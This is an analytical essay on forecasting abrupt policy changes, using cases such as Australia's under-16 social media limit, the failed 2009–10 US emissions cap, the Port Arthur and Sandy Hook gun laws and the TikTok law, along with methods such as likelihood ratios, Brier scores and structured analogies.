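Good Judgment Open's *When will the CDC's novel coronavirus travel notice for China be lowered* (2020), which opened on February 7, was about when an existing warning would end, not which new restrictions would follow. The correct answer was no earlier than June.

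A more relevant question was Metaculus' *Will any city or town in the US be put under mandated lockdown* (2020), which opened on March 1. The 63 forecasters ended up at 93%, and the answer was yes. We can learn little from the 93% about whether anyone foresaw the first order, because the question closed on March 17, a day after counties around San Francisco ordered residents to stay at home. The forecasts from the first few days of March would be a much better test.

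The best-documented forecast was about the disease. On February 20 a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, gave a 3% chance that WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. Two weeks later they saw no reason to change this estimate, according to Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, but WHO did report more than 200,000. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* points out that investors did little better, since share prices hit a record in February and didn't really collapse until mid-March.

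Anyone who accepted the 3% would have underestimated the chance of closures too, however well they understood politics. Suppose a forecaster thought an American city had a 90% chance of a lockdown by the end of March if cases passed 200,000, and a 5% chance if they didn't. With a 3% chance of that many cases, the overall chance of a lockdown would be 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.05, or about 8%. With a 50% chance of that many cases, the same political judgments would give about 48%.

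### Why a lockdown is easier to copy than a law

Closures were strict but temporary, and many governments already had the power to order them. Ministers made England's first lockdown rules under a 1984 public health act. The rules took effect on March 26, 2020, and the House of Commons didn't vote on them until May. They were due to expire after six months, and ministers had to review them every three weeks.

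The two-week cascade of March 2020 is a poor guide to how fast a permanent technology ban would spread. A permanent control usually has to get through a legislature, which gives companies time to organize against it. It is also harder to undo, because a legislature has to repeal a bad law, while a minister who regrets copying another country's emergency order can let it lapse. The cascade still has some relevance, because some pandemic measures went beyond existing powers and needed new laws. Sebhatu and colleagues note that more than 100 countries had passed emergency legislation by May 2020.

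Using a measure once did not make it standard policy. WHO (2026) still advises against closing borders to slow influenza, and it still rates the evidence behind that advice as very low in certainty.

### Australia goes first

Australia's age limit is a better comparison, since it is permanent, needed a new law and imposes costs on some of the world's richest companies. Australia adopted it without a shock like Fukushima or a collapse like Enron's.

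In August 2023 the Australian government declined to require age checks even on pornography sites, because it thought the technology wasn't ready. In March 2024 the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller in which he blames smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. Perrino (2026) recalls in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* that Haidt's proposal to keep under-16s off social media drew wide attention.

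Australian politicians took up the idea within weeks. In May 2024 the premier of South Australia asked a retired chief justice to work out how to ban children under 14 from social media, and a large newspaper group began campaigning for a national limit. In June the federal opposition leader, Peter Dutton, promised a ban for under-16s within 100 days of winning the next election, which was due by May 2025. On September 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to legislate by the end of the year. The government introduced its bill on November 21, and Parliament passed it eight days later. The age limit took effect on December 10, 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies that don't take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts.

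In January 2024 a forecaster could reasonably have given such a law a 1% or 2% chance of passing by the end of the year. The precedents were weak. France had passed a law in 2023 requiring parental consent for under-15s, but it never took effect because it conflicted with EU law. In Florida, a bill to keep younger teenagers off social media was still before the state legislature.

Dutton's promise was the most useful early signal, because it meant that the main opposition party would not fight a ban and gave Albanese a reason to act before the election. A forecaster might then have raised the chance of a law by the end of 2024 to about 25%, and by the end of 2025 to well over half. After September 10, with both large parties in favor, an estimate of 85% or more would have been sensible. More than 140 academics and other experts signed an open letter against the ban in October, but it had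 little effect, just as scientists' doubts had done little to slow Superfund.

Australia also risked fairly little economic harm by going first. The largest platforms are foreign, so few Australian jobs depended on them. The age limit applies to every covered company that serves Australian users, so it put no domestic industry at a disadvantage against foreign rivals.

### The countries that followed

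By mid-October 2026, Perrino counted 11 countries that had passed or implemented a national age restriction: Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Seven had put a ban into effect. More than 60 countries were formally exploring restrictions.

China and Vietnam were not following Australia, since China had limited children's time online for years and Vietnam issued a decree on parental registration of children's accounts shortly before Australia's Parliament voted. Excluding them leaves eight countries. If about 60 governments have considered a limit since the vote, roughly 13% have adopted one so far. That share could rise much higher, since many of these governments took up the issue only recently.

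The rules also differ a lot. Brazil's law requires platforms to link under-16s' accounts to a parent's, which is much milder than a ban. The Irish Times' *What steps have other countries taken to protect children online?* (2026) reported in June that Canada was banning under-16s from social media, but Perrino treats the Canadian bill as an alternative to a ban because the bill focuses on safer design. Whether a prediction of a Canadian "ban" comes true could therefore depend on how "ban" is defined.

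Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban on social media for children. The European Commission has proposed a ban for under-13s and restrictions for under-15s, which would override national proposals across the EU's 27 countries. If the EU adopts the plan, a single decision will set limits in all 27, so a forecaster should not treat them as 27 separate chances.

### Early results, and whether they matter

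In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. But more than 80% of under-16s were still using social media accounts in the rule's first few months, according to research by Australia's online safety regulator and a study in the *British Medical Journal*, both of which Perrino cites. Only 7% of Australian children said they had used a VPN, software that hides a user's location, to get around the rule. Most didn't need one because there were easier methods. For example, some children drew on a mustache to fool software that estimates age from a face.

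Teenagers also have little reason to leave a platform while their friends are still on it. Each will comply only once enough others have, just as people in Granovetter's model join a riot only once enough others have joined. Stricter enforcement might therefore have little effect until it suddenly has a large one. A few months of data aren't enough to tell whether that will happen, or whether the limit has made children any healthier.

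There is little sign yet that poor early compliance with Australia's age limit has slowed adoption elsewhere, as it should have if governments were mainly learning from Australia's results. In June 2026, only six months after the Australian limit took effect, Britain announced that it planned to ban under-16s from apps such as Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (ABC News, *The UK is banning children's social media use*, 2026). Several other countries acted even earlier. This looks more like copying, or like learning that such a law is popular and that the companies will not simply leave.

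The companies may have more influence over when the rules take effect. Malaysia's ban requires checks of government identity documents. After platforms declined to comply, Malaysia quietly postponed the ban from June 2026 to January 2027. The platforms had reportedly objected that handling so many identity documents would put users' data at risk.

### Predicting the first adopter and the next ones

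Australia's age limit on social media was hard to predict because it depended on a contest between two party leaders that began only in mid-2024. Once Australia had acted, it was much easier to predict that at least one other country would follow. A forecaster in December 2024 might have given each of 20 interested governments a 10% chance of passing an age limit within two years. If those chances were independent, the probability that at least one would do so was 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

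Governments were watching one another, so their decisions were not independent. Copying makes it more likely that either nobody follows or many do. A 10% estimate of a country's chance of adopting a measure should therefore rise after each adoption elsewhere, especially by a neighbor or a country that voters often compare with their own.

It was still hard to predict which country would act next. Few people would have listed Gabon as a likely adopter in 2024, and Denmark, whose prime minister called for a ban in October 2025, was not among the 11 a year later. A forecaster would have done better to start with the domestic signs that preceded Australia's law, particularly support from both main parties and an approaching election, and then adjust the estimate for adoptions abroad.

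The lockdowns followed a similar pattern but left forecasters much less time. Almost nobody predicted Wuhan's, and Italy's surprised even specialists. After Italy locked down on March 10, 2020, a forecaster could have expected more European lockdowns with some confidence, but Spain's came four days later and France's within a week. Someone who updated their forecasts only once a month would have missed the whole series.

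## What the signals are worth when failures are counted

Nearly all the episodes described so far ended in a new rule, so they are a poor test of the signals that came before. They show how often a signal appears before a shift, but not how often it appears and nothing follows. For example, every one of those laws had a sponsor who gave speeches in its favor, but so did thousands of bills that failed.

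German gun law shows how easily researchers can miss failures. In *Rampage Shootings and Gun Control*, Hurka (2017) identified five shooting rampages in Germany between 1990 and 2010. Coverage of gun law in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* jumped after two of them, the school shootings in Erfurt in 2002 and Winnenden in 2009, and parliament tightened the law both times. A researcher who found cases by looking for bursts of coverage would have concluded that such shootings always lead to reform. The other three led to no reform, so the true rate was two in five.

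### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should change a forecast. It compares how often the signal appears before shifts with how often it appears when no shift follows:

likelihood ratio = P(signal, if a shift is coming) / P(signal, if no shift is coming)

Suppose a signal preceded all ten of the shifts in a study, but also appeared in 90% of the cases without a shift. Its ratio is 1.0 / 0.9, or about 1.1, which would raise a 3% forecast only to 3.3%. A signal that appeared before 40% of shifts, but in only 4% of the cases without one, has a ratio of 10 and would raise the same forecast to 24%. The second signal is more useful, even though it misses most shifts.

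To apply the ratio, a forecaster converts the probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a ban has a 3% chance of passing within two years, so the odds are 0.03 / 0.97, or about 0.031. Two signals then appear, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 3. If the signals are independent, the forecaster can multiply the odds by both ratios, which gives 0.031 × 12, or about 0.37. This is a probability of about 27%.

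Signals are seldom independent, though, because newspapers cover hearings and committees hold hearings on issues in the news. If the two signals overlap so much that together they multiply the odds by only 5, the odds rise to 0.15 and the probability to about 13%, which is half the forecast that counting the overlap twice would give.

A missing signal is also evidence. If a signal appears before 80% of shifts and in 20% of other cases, its presence multiplies the odds of a shift by 4, and its absence multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. A forecaster who started at 3% and waited long enough to be sure the signal wasn't coming should lower the estimate to about 0.8%.

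### An emissions cap that died in the Senate

On June 26, 2009, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Large polluters would have needed tradable permits for their emissions. The vote was 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. Listgarten (2022), in *One of the biggest failures in 50 years of energy policy*, lists Shell, General Electric, Ford, the utility PG&E and the mine workers' union among the bill's supporters.

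This support was well organized. Environmental groups and corporations had formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) in 2007, and it had 32 members by the end of 2008, according to Bartosiewicz and Miley. Opponents also had reason to fear something worse than the bill, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law, and the agency was preparing to do so. American CFC producers had faced much the same threat before the ozone treaty.

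The base rate was less encouraging. Bartosiewicz and Miley count three earlier cap-and-trade bills that reached a Senate floor vote between 2003 and 2008, and all three lost. Laplace's rule would have given the next one a 20% chance of passing [(0 + 1) / (3 + 2)].

In the spring of 2010 the Senate still "seemed poised to follow the House", according to the student journalism project Powering a Nation. The Democrat John Kerry, the independent Joe Lieberman and the Republican Lindsey Graham had written a milder bill, with $54 billion in loan guarantees and tax breaks for nuclear power. They had the support of some oil companies, including BP.

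Some campaigners had privately concluded in December 2009 that only a major disaster could create enough public pressure for a law, according to Earth Island Journal's *From Grand Bargain to Devil's Bargain*. On April 20, 2010, days before the senators planned to present their bill, BP's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and oil began pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. But the bill would have expanded offshore drilling, which was part of its appeal to the oil industry. The drilling plan backfired as the oil spread, according to a summary of *As the World Burns*, Lizza's account of the negotiations.

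Graham left the talks that week, citing a dispute with Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, that National Geographic (2010) called unrelated. Reid gave up on a comprehensive bill on July 22. He had at most 59 Democratic votes, and WBUR (2010) reported him saying that no Republican would back such a bill.

People who followed the bill disagree about why it failed. Edward Markey, who co-wrote it, blamed the health care law that Congress was debating at the same time, according to E&E News' *7 years later, failed Waxman-Markey bill still makes waves* (2016). The journalist Eric Pooley said in an interview with PBS (2010) that President Obama "just hung back". Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) reported that the political scientist Theda Skocpol faulted USCAP for making deals in Congress instead of rallying supporters, and for expecting its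 corporate members to deliver Republican votes.

Each explanation is plausible but hard to test on one bill. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* points out that with slightly different luck the bill would have passed, and everyone would now be praising USCAP's strategy. Corporate support would then look like a reliable signal. Even so, that support was probably a weaker signal than DuPont's defection, because many coal and oil companies were still fighting the cap in 2009, whereas the American CFC industry had moved together.

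### Port Arthur and Sandy Hook

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in the Australian state of Tasmania. Twelve days later, the federal government and all eight states and territories agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and to license and register the rest. *Special Firearms Meeting* (1996), the Australasian Police Ministers' Council's record of the resolutions, covers sale, ownership, manufacture and use, with narrow exceptions such as the police and professional pest control. Governments then bought and destroyed about 660,000 guns, at a cost of A$500 million.

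At the press conference that day, Prime Minister John Howard said nobody would have thought such an agreement "remotely achievable" two or three weeks earlier (Howard 1996, *Press Conference Parliament House, Canberra*). He was also claiming credit, but evidence from before the massacre supports his claim. Neither major party had promised national gun laws in the election that March, and the government of New South Wales, the largest state, opposed registering guns.

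Several of the usual signs had been present for years without any result. In August 1991, 90% of people polled in Sydney wanted a ban on semi-automatics, according to *The campaign for gun control*, a chapter by one of the campaigners. Police ministers had discussed gun control at 20 of their 29 meetings. *The arguments that carried Australia's 1996 gun law reforms*, published in The Conversation, counts Port Arthur as the 13th shooting in 18 years to kill at least five victims. A forecaster who knew only that the previous 12 had produced no national ban, and who applied Laplace's rule of succession, would have put the chance of a ban after the 13th at (0 + 1) / (12 + 2), or 7%.

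But this massacre was much deadlier than the others, and it happened in one of the states that had blocked reform. In 1987, after Tasmania and Queensland refused to join a national agreement, Barrie Unsworth, the premier of New South Wales, walked out of the summit and said it would take "a massacre in Tasmania" to reach an agreement. This was a very good conditional forecast because Unsworth had identified who needed to change their mind.

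*The 'perfect storm' of gun control* (Alpers and Ghazarian, 2019) also traces the agreement to a document that a working party of the police ministers' council had already written. Howard recalled that it took "all of five minutes" to work out what to do. The Australian constitution left most gun law to the states, so Howard let it be known that any state that refused would face a national referendum to take that power away, which the states could expect to lose with approval at 90–95%.

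Politicians had also overestimated the gun lobby. Labor in New South Wales believed gun control had made it lose the 1988 state election, although one analyst found that the issue could have decided at most five of the 20 seats the party lost. In a June 1996 poll, only 4% of voters said they would reject a candidate on a gun group's advice.

Sixteen years later, on December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The main proposal that reached the Senate was much milder than Australia's. Licensed dealers already had to check buyers' backgrounds, and an amendment by Democrat Joe Manchin and Republican Pat Toomey would have extended the checks to sales at gun shows and online. More than 90% of Americans supported checks on all buyers, according to WHYY's *Toomey background check amendment fails in Senate*.

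The amendment seemed to be gaining momentum. Manchin and Toomey announced their deal on April 10, 2013, and the Republican senator Chuck Grassley complained in the Congressional Record that the press had hailed it as a way to pass gun control. The next day, 68 senators voted to begin debate on the wider gun bill. On April 17, only 54 voted for the amendment, six short of the 60 it needed. Reid supported it but voted no for procedural reasons, so its actual support was 55 (The Washington Times, 2013). A ban on assault weapons, closer to what Australia had done, failed the same day by 40 to 60.

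No major part of the gun industry supported stricter controls. Its trade association backed a rival amendment from Grassley, according to Police Magazine. But Australia's gun dealers and shooting clubs had not supported stricter controls either, so the lack of industry support doesn't explain the difference.

### The episodes side by side

The table marks each signal as it stood shortly before the rule passed or failed. "Defection" means a leading company broke with its industry, as DuPont did. "Clear cause" means that people broadly agreed on what had caused the shock and that the proposed rule addressed that cause. "Leader moved" means someone whose support could settle the matter came out in favor.

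| Episode | Drafted text | Defection | Adopted elsewhere | High salience | Shock with clear cause | Threat of worse rule | Leader moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present | Disputed |
| Australian gun laws, 1996 | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
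| Volcker rule, 2010 | Present | Absent | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Present |
| German nuclear exit, 2011 | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present |
| European lockdowns, 2020 | Disputed | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| Australian age limit, 2024 | Present | Absent | Disputed | Present | Absent | Absent | Present |
| **Failed:** US emissions cap, 2010 | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Absent |
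| **Failed:** US gun rules, 2013 | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Disputed | Absent | Absent |

Some of the marks are debatable. The oil spill had a clear cause, but that cause was drilling rather than emissions. The Sandy Hook killer used guns his mother had bought legally, so wider background checks would not have stopped him. Reagan settled the American position on the ozone treaty in private and may have been undecided rather than opposed.

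Drafted texts and adoption elsewhere don't separate the successes from the failures, since both failures had them. The European Union had run an emissions market since 2005, and several countries had strict gun laws by 2013. Defection and the threat of a worse rule each appear in one of the two failures, but in only a minority of the successes. High salience preceded most of the successes, but also the gun vote.

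A shock with a clear cause is a slightly better signal. It was present before three of the seven successes and neither failure. Only a leader's change of mind separates the two groups well. It was present before six of the seven successes and neither failure, so its likelihood ratio, taken literally, is (6/7) / 0, or infinite. But if Toomey, a conservative whom few expected to sponsor gun control, counted as a pivotal leader, the ratio would fall to (6/7) / (1/2), or 1.7. The ratio depends too heavily on how one case is classified to be reliable yet.

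The signal also often comes late, because a leader's support tends to be one of the last steps before a law. Howard declared his intention to change the gun laws only 11 days before the agreement. But Obama endorsed the Volcker rule six months before it became law, leaving plenty of time for a useful forecast. Leaders can also support a change without achieving it, as Japan's did on nuclear power in 2012.

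These nine cases are all famous, and most of the marks come from accounts by people who knew the outcome. Both failures were also near misses. A drafted text looks worthless as a signal against near misses, but it might look valuable in a comparison with the thousands of ideas that nobody wrote down. The signals that separate a serious proposal from idle talk may differ from those that separate a law from a near miss.

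### Veto points

The table leaves out the number of veto points, which are the bodies that can each block a law. A federal law in the United States normally needs the House, the Senate and the president, and the filibuster means that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If n bodies each have an independent chance q of agreeing, then:

P(all agree) = qⁿ

If a proposal has a 70% chance of getting past each body (q = 70%), it has a 34% chance of getting past three and a 6% chance of getting past eight.

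The 60-vote rule clearly mattered in 2013. The background check amendment had the support of 55 senators and would have passed the Senate under a simple-majority rule, though the Republican House could still have stopped it. David Roberts, a columnist quoted by In These Times, blamed the same rule for the failure of the emissions cap. His claim is less certain, because the bill never came to a vote and several Democrats from coal and oil states had doubts about it.

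Yet counting veto points would have wrongly suggested that Australia's gun agreement was unlikely. The agreement needed nine governments, and any state could have undermined it by continuing to sell semi-automatics across its borders. The formula fails here because the nine decisions weren't independent. All nine governments faced the same public anger, and Howard's threat of a referendum meant that a state that refused would probably have ended up with the same law and less power.

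Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory held out for an exemption that would have let owners keep some shotguns after modifying them. In July 1996 Howard told reporters that a referendum was "a real distinct possibility", but denied that this was a threat. The following week, the three governments gave in, according to press reports collected by Gun Policy News.

The number of veto points alone can't explain the American results either. Obama signed the law containing the Volcker rule on July 21, 2010, and Reid abandoned the emissions cap the next day. Both bills needed 60 votes in the same Senate. Negotiators had won the last votes for the financial bill by weakening it, and nobody found an equivalent deal for the emissions cap.

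So the most useful questions are probably which body is most reluctant, what it wants, and what it would face if it refused. The answers also make the leader signal less ambiguous. Obama supported both the emissions cap and the gun rules, but he wasn't the person who needed persuading in either case. A forecaster who names the decisive people in advance can't decide afterwards that whoever changed sides was decisive.

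### Studies that include the failures

Hurka's study comes closest to a fair test because it covers all 17 rampage shootings in Western Europe from 1990 to 2010 that met a fixed definition, whether or not the law changed afterward. Five led to no real debate about gun law, and six led to debate but no change. The other six led to a change in the law, a rate of 35%, but two of those changes were minor. Counting only the larger ones, such as Britain's handgun ban after the 1996 school shooting in Dunblane, the rate is 24%.

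Hurka also rated the conditions after each of the 12 debated shootings, which makes it possible to calculate some rough likelihood ratios.

| Condition after the shooting | Law changed (6 cases) | No change (6 cases) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of reform not united | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Strong public demand for reform | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Debate focused mainly on guns | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where opponents stayed united in four cases and the law changed in none of them. If unity made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of all four being failures. That is decent evidence from 12 cases, but it is weaker because Hurka examined several conditions, and one was likely to stand out by chance. The pattern also fits the American gun vote, in which most Republicans stayed united.

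The last row is counterintuitive. Only one of the reforms followed a debate that focused on guns, with little talk of video games or mental health. Hurka concludes that there is no systematic relationship, which is reasonable with so few cases. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a clear cause as a strong signal.

Hurka also noticed that reform was more likely when gun control had been on the political agenda before the shooting, because governments had a proposal ready. Belgium had repeatedly tried to update its gun law before a racist shooting in Antwerp in 2006, and overhauled it soon afterwards. Switzerland had also debated gun control for years, but did not reform its gun law after a massacre in the regional parliament of Zug in 2001.

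The results on veto points are mixed. Britain, where a government with a majority can pass almost anything, made the most drastic change after Dunblane and none after a shooting in Cumbria in 2010. Hurka suggests that a country's institutions affect how far a reform goes more than whether it happens.

American states provide a much larger sample. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compares states that had just had a mass shooting with states that hadn't. Its data include more than 20,000 gun bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws, according to Poliquin. Legislatures considered 15% more gun bills in the year after a shooting, but the number of laws tightening gun rules did not increase significantly. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun rules doubled. A forecaster who took the extra bills as a sign of stricter rules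 would often have predicted the wrong direction.

Disasters in general may be just as weak a signal. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards in 85 countries. They measured how severe each country's disasters were from 2007 to 2011, relative to what was normal for that country, and checked whether its disaster policies had improved by 2015. About three quarters of the countries reported an improvement. Countries with fewer or milder disasters improved at least as much as the worst-hit ones, so a study of only the worst-hit countries might have credited the disasters for the improvement.

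That result calls for some caution because governments scored their own progress, and the policies were measures such as early warning systems, which nobody has much reason to oppose. Japan reported no improvement after the 2011 tsunami, while Chile, which had also suffered unusually large losses, reported one of the biggest improvements. Averages like these can hide a few countries in which a disaster was decisive.

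### What a fair dataset would need

No existing study covers strict technology controls in general. A fair study would start with a list compiled without regard to the outcome, such as every proposal to ban or license a technology in ten legislatures over thirty years. Researchers would then give each proposal the same deadline and look for signals only in documents from before the vote. Ideally, the people marking the signals would not know whether the proposal had passed.

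The hardest part is finding the failures. Even Hurka had to start from Wikipedia's lists of shootings because no academic database existed, and failed bills are less well documented than massacres. The researchers would also need to record which bodies could have blocked each proposal and when each signal appeared, since a signal that appears the day before a vote is of little use.

If 2% of proposals pass within two years, the list would need about 1,000 proposals to include 20 shifts. Researchers could study in detail only the 20 shifts and a random 100 of the 980 failures. This sampling would not bias the estimated likelihood ratio, because the ratio compares a signal's rate among shifts with its rate among failures. They would need the full count only for the base rate.

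## How well forecasters have predicted new laws

Nobody has built such a dataset, but some people wrote down probabilities before a vote, and anyone can compare those with what happened. This evidence is limited because most forecasting research is about wars, elections and prices, and the forecasters who considered new laws mostly predicted, correctly, that nothing would pass.

### Scoring a forecast

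Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone isn't very useful, because someone who gives every proposal the base rate will be well calibrated without showing which proposals are more likely to become law.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

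Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a legislature considers 100 strict proposals and passes three of them.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "no change" | 0% for all 100 | 0.0300 |
| Uses the base rate | 3% for all 100 | 0.0291 |
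| Picks out likely cases | 20% for ten proposals, of which two pass; 1% for the other 90, of which one passes | 0.0259 |

The forecaster who always predicts "no change" is right 97 times out of 100 and has an excellent Brier score, but misses all three new laws. The one who picks out likely cases puts two of the three on a list of ten, which would be very useful to a company or a campaigner but improves the score by only about 0.004. Comparing each score with the score from always forecasting the base rate is more informative. By that comparison, the error is 11% smaller for the forecaster who picks out likely cases and 3% larger for the one who always predicts "no change".

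A logarithmic score penalizes false certainty more heavily. Anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, however many easy questions they got right. A logarithmic score therefore seems better for studying sudden shifts.

Good forecasters are also hard to identify because drastic laws rarely pass. If ten proposals each have an independent 20% chance of passing, there is still an 11% chance that none passes. A forecaster who correctly gave each proposal a 20% chance could therefore look alarmist for years.

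### What the tournaments tested

The best-known study of political forecasting is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades, 284 experts gave Tetlock more than 80,000 probability estimates, typically for three possible outcomes per question, such as a party's share of seats rising, falling or staying about the same. The experts did little better than guesswork, and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated recent trends. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, which is a good reason to doubt claims that a law is politically impossible.

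Tetlock's next project was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams forecast the answers to about 500 questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. It trained some of them briefly in probability, put some into teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. The project beat the tournament's control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The top 2% of volunteers became known as superforecasters, and most of them continued to do well in later years.

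Some people can forecast politics well, at least a few months ahead. But IARPA's tournament focused on foreign affairs, such as whether a ruler would fall or a country would test a missile, and hardly any of the questions were about drastic domestic laws. The habits that helped forecasters, like starting from a base rate and updating often, ought to carry over to legislation, but the tournament didn't test this.

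### Rating past cases for similarity

People who discuss a possible new law often cite a single precedent. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspected that forecasters stop looking once they find a case that supports what they already think. In their example, officials approved an American oil refinery because a similar British port, Milford Haven, seemed safe. A supertanker later ran aground at Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

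In their remedy, an organizer describes the situation and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and notes which outcome it points to. The organizer, not the expert, then applies a fixed rule, such as choosing the outcome that the highest-rated case points to.

Suppose an expert had tried this in March 2024, when Congress was considering whether to force the sale of the video app TikTok. One precedent was the ban on TikTok on federal employees' devices, which Congress had passed inside a spending bill in December 2022. Another was the RESTRICT Act of 2023, a broader bill on foreign technology that did not pass. The rule would predict a law if the expert rated the device ban 7 and the RESTRICT Act 6, but no law if the ratings were reversed. The device ban would also have reminded the expert that such measures can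 pass inside bigger bills.

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that the experts wouldn't recognize them. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unaided expert judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Expert thought of only one analogy | 38% |
| Expert thought of two or more | 56% |
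| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Neither experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the problem with colleagues helped. The experts also tended to make their forecasts less accurate by contradicting their own analogies. In the 22 cases where they did this, they were right 25% of the time, whereas the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time.

These results are promising, but the 60% comes from only 23 forecasts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. None of the eight conflicts was about a new law. They included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and an artists' sit-in. In all three, somebody had to make a decision fairly soon. A legislature can do nothing, so the method probably needs analogies in which nothing happened, and people remember those least.

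### Models that read bills

Computer models can avoid the memory problem by using every bill. John Nay's *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (2017) covered nearly 70,000 bills introduced in the US Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 (about 3.6%) became law. Nay trained the model on earlier Congresses, then used it to predict which bills in the next Congress would become law. The model used each bill's text and context, such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party.

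When a bill was introduced, its context predicted its outcome better than its text did. The text of the latest version predicted the outcome better than context did, which makes sense because committees probably mean to pass a bill they keep rewriting. Combining text and context always worked best.

Such a model is a good way to get a base rate suited to a particular bill, but it's less useful for rare, strict ones. Most of the laws it learns from are routine, so it can do well overall by recognizing routine bills, such as those that name post offices. Strict rules also tend to pass as part of other bills. The TikTok bill that made headlines in March 2024, H.R. 7521, never became law under that number. Congress enacted a nearly identical text as part of H.R. 815, which began as a bill on emergency care for veterans. A model that scored each bill separately could have correctly predicted that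 H.R. 7521 would not become law and that H.R. 815 would, and still missed the TikTok law.

### An inevitable response that didn't come on time

In 2018 the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported network of investors, commissioned a project called the Inevitable Policy Response. The project publicly forecast that governments would respond to climate change by 2025 in a way that was "forceful, abrupt, and disorderly". Using logic similar to punctuated equilibrium theory, it reasoned that governments were doing too little, pressure to act was building, and the longer governments waited, the more abruptly they would have to act.

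Some of the forecast's details were easy to check because they came with dates. IPE's *US carbon price scheme announced by 2025 in new IPR-for-PRI forecast* reported a prediction that the US would announce a carbon price scheme by 2025. One of the forecast's lead authors told The Asset that the turning point would come in 2023–25, when governments were scheduled to review their progress under the Paris climate agreement.

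The forecasters became more confident over time. In a revision, PRI (2021) still expected forceful responses by 2025. In a document on the new forecast, PRI cited President Biden's election and China's target of net zero emissions by 2060 as support for the general thesis. PRI did not expect the 2021 climate summit to deliver everything, and looked ahead to the 2023 review and the 2025 round of national pledges.

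Governments held the review on schedule, but no general shift in climate policy followed. The United States passed very large clean energy subsidies in 2022, cut many of them back in 2025, and never announced a national carbon price. Canada dropped its carbon charge on consumers in April 2025. Inevitable Policy Response's *2025 Transition Forecast* (2025) recorded no major acceleration in climate policy during 2024, although most of the 21 countries it tracked had kept up their momentum. By then the project had also changed its method and was reporting the median view of about 250 experts. They expected emissions consistent with about 2°C of warming, whereas the earlier forecast had implied 1.8°C. The project did not score the American carbon price, partly because it received too few reliable answers.

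A defender of PRI's forecast could call the 2022 subsidies "forceful", since the word is vague enough to include them. PRI also described only "some further policy response" as inevitable, which no outcome could have disproved. The forecast could be tested only by its date, which was wrong. The theory of built-up pressure may be right about how policy moves, but Baumgartner and Jones never thought it could predict when. A scheduled meeting doesn't make the timing predictable either, unless an influential government is ready to act when the meeting takes place.

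### TikTok, from 1% to law

The American law on TikTok has the best record of dated probability forecasts. Legislation looked very unlikely at the end of 2023 but was law by April 2024. The case is an imperfect example of a sudden shift, because the Trump administration had tried to ban the app by executive order in 2020, so the idea was never quite fringe.

| Date of forecast | Event | Probability | Outcome |
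|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Law by January 15, 2023 | 6% | No |
| End of 2023 | Law by the end of 2023 | 1% | No |
| Mid-March 2024 | Senate passes the bill within the month | 43% | No |
| Mid-March 2024 | Senate passes it within the year | 71% | Yes |
| April 23, 2024 | Senate passes it by the end of April | 99% | Yes |
| April 24, 2024 | Law before July 15, 2024 | 79% | Yes |

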